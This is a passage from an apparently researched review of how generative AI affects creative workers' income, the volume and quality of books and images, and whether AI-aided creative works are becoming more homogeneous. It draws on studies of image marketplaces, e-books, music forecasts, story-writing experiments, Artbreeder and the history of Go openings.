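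The losses may be somewhat smaller than they look. Some artists who stopped selling conventional pictures may have switched to generated ones. Others may have moved into the subjects where the marketplace still banned generated images, which would raise production in the comparison group and exaggerate the fall elsewhere.

The effect on variety is less clear, since customers can have many more pictures to choose from without having many more kinds of picture. The 2025 version of the study reported a rise in variety of 28 to 35 per cent. The 2026 version stresses that generated images cluster around similar characteristics, while conventional artists have moved into niches.

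Artists who share their work for free have also posted less of it. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a Japanese website for anime and manga art, around the launch of the NovelAI image generator in October 2022. They compared illustrators with comic artists because the generator was bad at keeping a character consistent from one panel to the next. By November, AI-generated work made up about 22 per cent of new illustrations but only 4 per cent of new comics. Illustrators who did not use AI posted 10.1 per cent less as a result, and those who linked to a site where they sold their work posted 14.3 per cent less.

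Artists don't earn income directly from free posts, but they use them to attract paying subscribers. Illustrations also received fewer bookmarks from viewers. The decline was steeper among artists who drew characters that AI users also favoured, so competition probably explains part of it. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of the artists already on the site took up AI, so most of the competition came from newcomers.

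Lin's *Hiding From Generative AI* found a larger decline on DeviantArt, where digital artists published 21 per cent fewer works than craft artists after the site introduced an image generator. DeviantArt also made artists' work available for training by default, so some may have withheld it for that reason rather than because they had lost viewers.

### How averages can hide losses

Average earnings in national statistics can stay steady or rise while work disappears from these websites. Suppose that eight illustrators earn $50,000 each and two beginners earn $10,000 each. The average is $42,000. If both beginners quit, the average rises to $50,000, even though illustrators' total earnings fall by $20,000.

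The American Community Survey assigns each person one occupation, so an illustrator who now mainly drives a delivery van counts as a driver, and a schoolteacher who has lost weekend commissions was never counted as an artist. The occupations are also broad. "Music directors and composers" includes both church choir conductors and people who write music for advertisements, but only the second group is at much risk of losing work to Suno. Averages like these can be accurate and still consistent with the survey in which 54 per cent of working artists, nearly all of them opposed to AI, said that it had reduced their income.

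Interviews can reach people whom the statistics miss. In *The Starving Artist vs. A.I*, the sociologists Petre and Ticona write about a year of conversations with authors, screenwriters, voice actors, visual artists and union leaders. They conclude that AI threatens people's ability to make a living from creative work more than it threatens creativity itself. Karla Ortiz, an illustrator from a lower-middle-class family in Puerto Rico, coloured comics and made art for video-game companies early in her career. She says she could not have lived as an artist without such jobs, and that many people can't find them today because employers use AI.

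This is Ortiz's testimony, and she is not neutral, since she joined a lawsuit against the developers of image generators in 2023. She knows first-hand what the jobs did for her, but her account of why others can't find them is less certain, because game companies and publishers also cut jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

Petre and Ticona add that jobs may disappear even where the tools do the work badly. They draw on a 1983 paper by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, who argued that organisations copy one another when they don't understand a technology well. A studio might adopt AI because its rivals have, without knowing whether it saves money. Sam Wheeler, who runs the Writers Guild of America East, has seen companies firmly resist limits on AI in contract talks, although they seemed to have no definite plans for using it.

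### Three times as many books

The best measurements of what happens when AI makes works cheap to produce come from books. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) counts new English-language e-books on Amazon, which rose from about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 to more than 300,000 a month in late 2025. The number of new travel books grew about ninefold. Reimers and Waldfogel also ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through an AI detector, which found almost no AI text in books published before 2023 but some in more than half of those from 2025.

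Average quality fell, as measured by popularity with readers, which the researchers estimate mainly from how many ratings a book receives. Books with AI text receive about 61 per cent fewer ratings than others in the same category and month, after adjusting for time on sale. This is mostly because less successful and less experienced authors are more likely to use AI. But when the same author publishes books with and without AI text, the ones with it still do worse.

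Yet in the May 2026 version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that books with AI text raised readers' total consumer surplus by 0.4 per cent in 2023, 3.3 per cent in 2024 and 7.2 per cent in 2025. Consumer surplus is the difference between what people would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. Someone who would have paid $12 for a $4 book has a surplus of $8.

The number of books and the surplus to readers can both rise while average quality falls. Suppose that publishers release 100 books a month, of which ten have 1,000 readers each and the rest have none, for an average of 100. Then another 200 generated books come out each month, and five of these have 500 readers each. There are now three times as many books and the average has fallen to about 42 readers, but the original ten are still on sale and readers have five more books that they like.

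How much those five are worth depends on whether their readers would otherwise have been happy with one of the ten. Reimers and Waldfogel allow for this with a standard model of demand, in which surplus is proportional to:

ln[1 + (Σⱼ e^(δⱼ ÷ (1 − σ)))^(1 − σ)]

Here δⱼ is the average appeal of book *j*, and σ, which lies between 0 and 1, is higher when readers treat books as more interchangeable. If the number of equally appealing books triples, the sum triples, but raising it to the power 1 − σ shrinks the increase. The result is three times as large with σ at 0, about 1.8 times as large with σ at 0.443 (the value the researchers took from their earlier work), and 1.3 times as large with σ at 0.75. Generated books add less than this because they are less appealing. The estimate for 2025 ranges from 3.2 per cent with σ at 0.75 to 9.8 per cent with σ at 0.25.

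The model could not have shown a loss, because it adds books to a fixed set of human-written ones, and in this kind of model an extra book can never make readers worse off. In reality, people may waste time on bad books or miss good ones among them. The size of the gain is therefore more informative than its existence, but the size is uncertain. In January 2026 Reimers and Waldfogel thought that AI could eventually raise surplus by a quarter to a half. In their latest summary, under the new title *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, they give no percentage and say that surplus rose "only modestly".

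The 200 most popular new books in each category each month did not improve either. The gains came from books further down the rankings, so readers have more decent books to choose from.

Authors who were already publishing before ChatGPT have released more books since, and the number they write without AI has held steady. Conventional artists on the image marketplace, by contrast, sold less and left. One likely reason for the difference is that readers follow particular authors, while someone who needs a picture of a woman filling up a car rarely cares who took it.

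If so, music should divide in the same way, with piano music for sleeping resembling a stock image and a new album by a favourite singer resembling a novel. Songs are also like e-books in that anyone can release them and nobody knows beforehand which will succeed. But listeners have probably gained less so far, at least on Deezer, where people play few generated tracks.

The result is less likely to apply to feature films. Even *Critterz*, made with OpenAI's help, had a budget of up to $30 million, and cinemas have a limited number of screens. Short online videos are a closer match, but nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for them or for music.

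### Forecasts for 2028

The most widely quoted figures on musicians' and film-makers' losses are forecasts. CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, commissioned them from the consultancy PMP Strategy and published them in December 2024. By 2028, creators would lose 24 per cent of their income in music and 21 per cent in film and television. heise's *AI study* reports that AI companies' turnover would rise from €3 billion to €64 billion over the same period. A UNESCO report of February 2026 gave the same two percentages, so it probably repeated the forecast rather than confirming it independently.

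CISAC has an interest in this forecast, because its members would collect the licence fees that it wants governments to require, though that doesn't make the forecast wrong. According to GEMA's *Global economic study shows human creators' future at risk from generative AI*, the forecast assumes that regulation stays as it was. It counts losses both from developers using works without paying and from generated works replacing human ones. The unpaid fees are money that creators never had, so they are a loss only if one thinks that creators were owed them. The forecast's assumptions are already partly out of date, because record companies and collecting societies have begun to license music to AI companies.

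Royalties have not yet fallen. CISAC's member societies collected about €14 billion in 2024, roughly 7 per cent more than in 2023. This does not refute the forecast, which concerns 2028. Royalties could also keep rising while creators earn much less than they would have without AI. For example, if royalties of €100 would have grown to €140 without AI, a 24 per cent loss would still leave about €106. Testing the forecast therefore requires an estimate of what royalties would have been without AI, as well as the total collected.

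Goldmedia's *AI and Music*, written for two of CISAC's members, the German society GEMA and its French counterpart SACEM, forecast that the market for generative AI in music would grow from about $300 million in 2023 to $3.1 billion in 2028, or roughly 60 per cent a year. Fast growth is believable, since Suno's annual revenue alone matched the 2023 figure by early 2026. But it is unclear how much of this money would otherwise have gone to musicians, because someone who pays Suno to make songs for fun may not have cancelled anything else.

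### Small jobs and later careers

Small creative incomes matter to the whole art world, not just to the people who earn them. Beginners are paid to practise and meet people who can hire them later, as Trisha Yearwood did at demo sessions. Petre and Ticona reject the reassurance, which they attribute to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI will replace the "median human" in a field but not the best. A writer who is average at 25 may be excellent at 45, but only after twenty years of writing. If writers can't earn anything during those years, the ones who continue, if any do, will mostly be those with family money.

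*From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that the damage to freelancers could compound. As their rates fall, they have to work faster and rely more on AI, which leaves less time to learn a skill properly. Weaker skills then make it harder to charge more. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about freelancers in general, and nobody has yet followed a group of them for long enough to test it.

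Some evidence points the other way. On Upwork the most successful freelancers lost the most, so beginners are not the only ones at risk. Getting started has also become easier. The number of active artists on the image marketplace rose by 47 per cent, and thousands of people have published a first book with the help of AI. These newcomers may learn a good deal by themselves, but selling pictures through a website doesn't let them work alongside an art director.

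The studies show that some kinds of paid work have shrunk and that some conventional artists have stopped selling. They do not show that those artists were beginners, or that there will be fewer good artists later. Testing this would require following people for ten years or more from their first small jobs, and the tools have been in wide use for only four. On the image marketplace, the average quality of conventional pictures rose by 2 per cent, apparently because weaker artists left, though some of them might have become good.

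## Whether the works are becoming more alike

Generative models could increase the number of works while making them less varied. People who use the same few models may make similar things, and several of the artists who had worked with older systems already found the newer ones' pictures predictable. But works also need something in common. Becker's composer could create tension by holding back a note only because listeners knew the scale and expected to hear it. Knowing how much similarity audiences like would therefore help in judging whether works have become too similar.

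### How typical a hit song is

Askin and Mauskapf (2017), in *What Makes Popular Culture Popular?*, studied songs that appeared on Billboard's Hot 100, the main American singles chart, between 1958 and 2016. For 25,102 of them they obtained complete data from the Echo Nest, a music-data company that Spotify bought in 2014. The company's software described each song by features such as tempo, key, "danceability" and "acousticness". Askin and Mauskapf put eleven of these features on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared each pair of songs by cosine similarity:

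similarity = Σ aₖbₖ ÷ (√Σ aₖ² × √Σ bₖ²)

aₖ and bₖ are the two songs' values for feature *k*. If danceability and energy were the only features, a song with values of 0.8 and 0.4 and a song with values of 0.4 and 0.8 would have a similarity of 0.64 ÷ 0.8 = 0.8. The formula compares proportions, so a song with values of 0.4 and 0.2 would count as identical to the first, although it is half as danceable and energetic.

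A country song and a reggae song can get a high similarity score and still sound quite different, so the researchers multiplied each pair's score by the similarity of the two genres. If two songs score 0.75 and their genres score 0.8, the final score is 0.6. A song's typicality is its average similarity to the songs that charted in the year before it appeared.

Moderately unusual songs did best. Very typical songs and the most unusual ones were less likely to reach the top of the chart, even after adjustment for genre, record label and the artist's earlier hits. The average song had a typicality of 0.81. The Beatles' "Come Together", which reached number one in 1969, scored 0.66, mainly because it has less energy and a darker mood than most hits of its time. But the advantage is small. A song with a typicality of 0.75 stayed on the chart for about eleven and a half weeks instead of eleven.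 The data leave out lyrics and songs that never charted, some of which may have failed because they were too strange.

Unusual songs were more common on the chart from the 1970s to the 1990s, and songs grew more typical after 2000. The Pudding (2018), an online magazine that used Askin and Mauskapf's data, found that the hits of 2012 to 2016 were more alike than those of any earlier period. Popular music was therefore already converging before anyone could generate a finished song from a text prompt. If the hits of 2026 are even more alike, that alone won't show that generative models are responsible.

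### Novel works that resemble one another

Youngblood and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement about AI and creativity comes from treating novelty and diversity as the same measure. Novelty is how far a single work departs from earlier works, and diversity is how much the works in a set differ from one another. A tool can increase one while reducing the other.

In a simplified example, each work is a point on a line, with earlier work at 0. Four people make works without help, and four others make works using the same model.

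| Group | Positions of the works | Novelty (average distance from 0) | Diversity (average distance between pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Aided | 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 | 3.75 | 0.83 |

Every aided work is at least as novel as the most novel unaided one, so each person who used the model has reason to be pleased. But the four aided works are nearly alike, which a critic judging them one at a time would not notice.

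Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found this pattern in an experiment on fiction. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five ideas. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

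Writers who could get five ideas from AI produced stories that readers rated 8.1 per cent more novel and 9.0 per cent more useful, meaning suitable for the audience and likely to make a publishable book. The gains went mainly to writers who had scored poorly on a creativity test, in which they had to list ten words as different from one another as possible. The highest scorers gained almost nothing.

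To measure diversity, Doshi and Hauser used a model that turns each story into a list of numbers, then calculated its cosine similarity to the average of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one GPT-4 idea raised the similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores of the unaided stories spanned about eight points, so these increases were roughly a tenth of that range. The aided stories also stayed close to the ideas GPT-4 had offered, which suggests that writers developed those ideas instead of using them to think of something else.

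*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Human Creativity, and Art* (Zhou and Lee, 2024) looked for similar effects outside the laboratory, in more than four million works by over 50,000 users of an online art platform. Artists who adopted image generators produced about 25 per cent more works, and viewers were about 50 per cent more likely to mark their works as favourites. The most novel subjects these artists depicted became more novel, but their average subject became less so. In visual style, both the average and the most novel works became less novel.

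Unlike in the example on the line, where every aided work is highly novel, the typical work on the platform moved closer to what already existed, while a few moved further from it than before. An artist who makes more pictures has more chances of making a very unusual one, even if most are routine. The images came from early versions of the tools, so the loss of visual novelty may not hold for newer versions.

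A later study of text-to-image tools, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, counted new ideas instead of measuring the average novelty of works. After the release of Stable Diffusion, creators who used AI contributed new ideas faster than those who did not. A small group contributed most of the new ideas after Midjourney's release, but a wider range of people contributed them once open-source models and tools became available. The number of ideas in an art form can therefore grow even if the average work becomes less novel.

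The clearest case of narrowing comes from a brainstorming study by Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), which Youngblood and colleagues describe. Participants had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Every unaided idea was unique, but 94 per cent of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT overlapped with others. Nine people, working separately, named their toy the "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

### Many people drawing from one distribution

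A generative model assigns a probability to each possible output, and everyone who makes a similar request draws from roughly the same distribution. Suppose that a model suggests one plot to 30 per cent of its users and each of 70 other plots to 1 per cent. The chance that two users receive the same plot is:

0.3² + 70 × 0.01² = 0.097

That chance is nearly 10 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if people working without the model were equally likely to choose any of 100 plots. The plot the model suggests most often may well be better than what most people would have invented, so each user can benefit even though the stories as a whole become less varied.

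Users can't easily see that their ideas are becoming more like other people's. Someone who asks for ten plots may get ten different ones, without knowing that a stranger has received most of the same ten. This fits a finding by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), also reported by Youngblood and colleagues. Each participant's own ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with a tool that did not use AI, but different participants' ideas were more alike with ChatGPT.

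Generative AI makes works more alike only if a model produces some outputs much more often than others and many people accept those outputs. If a model spread its suggestions evenly over a million good plots, many people could use it and rarely get the same one. Youngblood and colleagues attribute the problem to shared sampling and not to the models themselves, which understates the models' role. Training on average human preferences, such as those behind LAION's aesthetic filter, probably concentrates a model's outputs further.

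The effect could also build up, because developers collect generated text and images from the web and use them to train later models. A model trained repeatedly on its own output can lose variety until it produces only a few dominant traits, which researchers call model collapse. Developers can limit this by filtering their data and continuing to include work made by people.

### When makers see one another's work

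A weakness of most of these experiments is that the participants worked in isolation. Doshi and Hauser's writers never saw one another's stories, and the people inventing toys never saw one another's ideas. Youngblood and colleagues object that isolated participants do not become a population when their work is pooled. Members of an art world see what others are making, copy some of it and avoid some of it. If Askin and Mauskapf are right, a songwriter who hears the same kind of chorus everywhere has a commercial reason to write a different one. On the image marketplace that began accepting generated pictures, conventional artists moved into niches.

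The objection is a good reason not to treat these experiments as forecasts, but they still show that a shared model gives isolated people similar starting points. The objection applies less to Zhou and Lee's study, in which artists could see one another's work. Seeing others' work may not restore variety, though, since people often copy whatever is popular.

Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, tested what happens when stories pass from one maker to the next. Each network was a five-by-five grid with a person or GPT-4o at each position. Every network began with the same story, in which a man called John cannot find his key because his cat is playing with it behind the front door. In each of 25 rounds, the person or model at each position chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it. Each person took part only once.

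Stories in the GPT-4o-only network started out the most varied but gradually became more alike. Many turned to outer space as a subject and used words such as "celestial". In the network of people, John, the cat and the keys stayed in the stories to the end. The mixed network's stories started out less varied than those of the GPT-4o network but ended as the most varied of the three. People tended to keep parts of the story they received, while the model tended to replace them, so the mixed network had both continuity and new material.

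Readers did not rate the more varied stories as more creative. The mixed network's stories averaged 2.33 out of 5 for creativity, compared with 2.48 for people's and 3.57 for GPT-4o's, although the mixed network's ratings rose over time. Each condition had 625 stories, the number that one network of 25 positions would produce in 25 rounds, so there was apparently only one network of each kind. Some of the differences between them may therefore be due to chance, since Music Lab's eight charts showed how differently identical groups can develop. The measure of diversity may also overstate the variety in a mixed network, because a set of stories that is half about John's keys and half about the cosmos will seem varied even if each half is repetitive.

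A larger version of the experiment, reported in *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity* (2026), answers some of these doubts. It involved 1,363 people and 7,865 AI bots. Mixed networks again produced the most diverse stories, and this time the stories were also highly creative. People in mixed networks also wrote more varied stories than people who received stories only from other people. The variety therefore came partly from a change in what people wrote, not just from combining human and AI styles.

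### Searching for a hidden word

A second experiment found that mixing people and models helped, but its result for variety was different. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), players tried to find a hidden word and received a score for how close each guess was in meaning. Each player made ten guesses and the best one went to the next player, for ten rounds in all. Some groups consisted of people, some of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some of both. The people did not know that any of the guesses came from a model.

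Mixed groups scored highest, averaging 87.8, compared with 65.3 for Gemini alone. Groups of people scored in between but caught up with the mixed groups in the last two rounds. When Gemini played alone, it searched near the previous best guess in 99 per cent of rounds, even if that guess was poor. With "compass" as the hidden word, for example, it kept returning to musical instruments. People were more likely to try something unrelated when the hint had a low score. In mixed groups, their guesses gave Gemini better places to search and its own scores improved, while people's scores hardly changed.

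In the average word game played by groups of Gemini models, only 37 per cent of the guesses were different words. The figure was 58 per cent in mixed groups and higher in groups of people. Youngblood and colleagues write that mixed groups can be more diverse than groups of either kind alone. That was true of the stories, but in the word game mixed groups were more diverse than the Gemini groups and less diverse than the groups of people.

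The word game has one right answer, so good players should converge on it, and a group that never repeats itself may be failing to find it. A story has no correct ending, so the results for stories are probably a better guide to art, though elaborating on a paragraph for a few minutes is very different from writing a novel or making a film.

### Remix parties on Artbreeder

The largest study of people building on one another's generated pictures comes from Artbreeder, a website where users combine existing images and text into new ones. Its daily "remix parties" start with one image, and anyone can remix that image or any other entry. The site asks them to keep part of the original while adding a twist. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (Youngblood, Nusz and Simon, 2026) collected 130,882 images from 368 parties held between April 2024 and May 2025. It used half of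 the parties to teach a program what was usual on the site, then measured how unusual the images from the other half were.

The study's preprint of May 2026 reported that users gave more likes to novel images but preferred to remix less novel ones, and the review by Youngblood and colleagues repeats this claim. The version published in October corrects this claim, because the preprint had used a statistical model that did not suit the data. That model predicted that only 43 per cent of the images would have no remixes, but the actual figure was nearly 65 per cent. With a better model, novelty has no clear relationship with the number of remixes.

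The researchers still found that users preferred to build on simpler images. An image one standard deviation more detailed than average received about 7 per cent fewer remixes but no fewer likes. An image one standard deviation more novel than average received about 4 per cent more likes. Youngblood, Nusz and Simon compare the simple images to the drum breaks that hip-hop producers sample. But all the factors in the analysis together explain only about 7 per cent of the variation in remixes, and an image's detail mattered less than when it appeared on the site.

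Remixes also stayed closer to their sources as a party went on, with the distance between them falling from 0.45 after one step to 0.30 after thirteen or more. Pictures dominated by people became more common and scenes less so. The share of close-up portraits of women rose by about three percentage points, while that of landscapes and architecture fell by five. The published paper finds only weak signs that the images gathered around fewer themes, although the preprint had described them converging on themes such as steampunk and alien architecture.

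The study included no remix parties without a generative model, so it cannot show whether the model or the users caused the drift towards portraits. The model may produce such portraits easily, or users may have learned that other users like them. The instruction to keep part of the original would also limit how far people departed from it, whatever tools they had.

### Go openings before and after AlphaGo

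The board game Go provides a much longer record, since professionals have recorded their games for centuries. This helps separate the effect of a model from the effect of the network through which ideas spread. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol, and players have since studied with programs stronger than any human.

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed the first two moves of 118,348 games that people played against each other between 1600 and 2024. He measured diversity as an effective number of openings:

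D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of games that begin with opening *i*. If players use four openings equally often, D is 4. If they use one in 85 per cent of games and each of the other three in 5 per cent, D is about 1.8. The record contains 256 different openings, but D for all the games together is about 11 because players rely heavily on a few of them.

Go players experimented a great deal with openings in the early 1930s, but most of those openings disappeared after the Second World War. Diversity recovered by the early 1980s, then fell to low points in 1996 and 2012, before AlphaGo. After 2016 diversity rose moderately, and the mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018 before settling down, but players did not adopt any major new family of openings.

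The decline came as players went from many small groups, each with its own ideas, to a few very large ones by the internet era. Online servers and databases let good ideas reach everyone quickly, but they could also spread bad verdicts on openings. The years with the most players had some of the least varied openings. Like the study of Broadway's creators, Beheim's results suggest that groups do best with some ties between them but not too many.

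This is a correlation, and Go, unlike art, has winners. Players may also have dropped some openings because they were weak. In support of that explanation, programs that taught themselves without human games came to favour many of the same openings as human players. No comparable test exists for songs. But the record shows that a creative practice can narrow for decades without strong AI, so a fall in diversity after a model arrives is not enough evidence that the model caused it.

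Charts, playlists and recommendations connect listeners much as online servers connected Go players. They may encourage musicians to imitate what is already popular, which may partly explain why hits became more alike after 2000, though neither Askin and Mauskapf nor The Pudding tested this. Rankings can also narrow what people hear without changing what musicians make, as the download counts did in Music Lab. The opposite may be happening with generated music on Deezer, where people play so few of the tracks that most listeners would hardly notice if they all sounded alike.

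An experiment could separate these causes by comparing four groups of musicians, who would have a generative model, a popularity chart, both, or neither. If songs became more alike only in the groups with the model, the chart would not be the cause. None of the studies described here has this design. The two causes may also reinforce each other. Youngblood and colleagues point out that if many people use the same model to suggest ideas and to rank them, it will influence both what they consider and what they keep.

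### Ways to keep works varied

Researchers have tested several remedies, though mostly on text.

| Remedy | Where researchers tried it | Effect on diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions from ten AI personas | Short stories | Stayed at the level of unaided writers |
| More randomness in a model's output | Word game | Rose slightly |
| Two models from different companies | Word game | No change |
| GPT and Claude in one network | Passed-on stories | Partial benefits, for creativity, diversity or both |
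| People and models together | Word game | Higher than for a model alone, lower than for people |
| People and models together | Passed-on stories | Highest of all |

*Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect* (2026) extends Doshi and Hauser's experiment. The researchers prompted a model to take on ten different personas, generated 300 plots and gave some of them to writers. The stories remained about as varied as those by people working alone, and there was some evidence that they became more varied when each writer received a single plot. This is encouraging because a company could vary its tool's instructions from one user to the next without needing a new model. However, users who want the most popular kind of picture might prefer the tool as it was.

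In the experiment by Li and colleagues, adding randomness or a second model did less for variety. Making Gemini's output more random produced a few more unusual guesses but did not improve scores. Combining Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 raised the average score to 72.8, still well below the average for groups that included people, and did not change the variety of guesses. Models from different companies may not give users much real choice when the companies train on much the same web pages and aim for the same kind of helpful answer.

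Mixing people and models looks more promising, but researchers still know little about the right proportions. In the word game people took about half the rounds, and Shiiku and colleagues planned an equal split in their first experiment, so neither result shows what happens on a website where generated works greatly outnumber the others. But a few machines can have a lasting influence. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment with a problem-solving strategy that only one person in 600 discovered alone. After three AI agents introduced it to the first generation of players, it lasted through four later generations made up only of people.

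Artists can also train models on small datasets of their own, as Anna Ridler did with her tulips. Youngblood and colleagues argue that this lets artists use a model's quirks as a personal signature instead of inheriting the tendencies of a large general model. The reasoning is sound, since artists with different datasets no longer draw from the same distribution, but Youngblood and colleagues cite no measurement of whether these artists' works differ more from one another as a result. Fine-tuning a large model may add less variety. A hundred illustrators who fine-tuned the same one might each get a recognisable line and palette but still end up with similar compositions.
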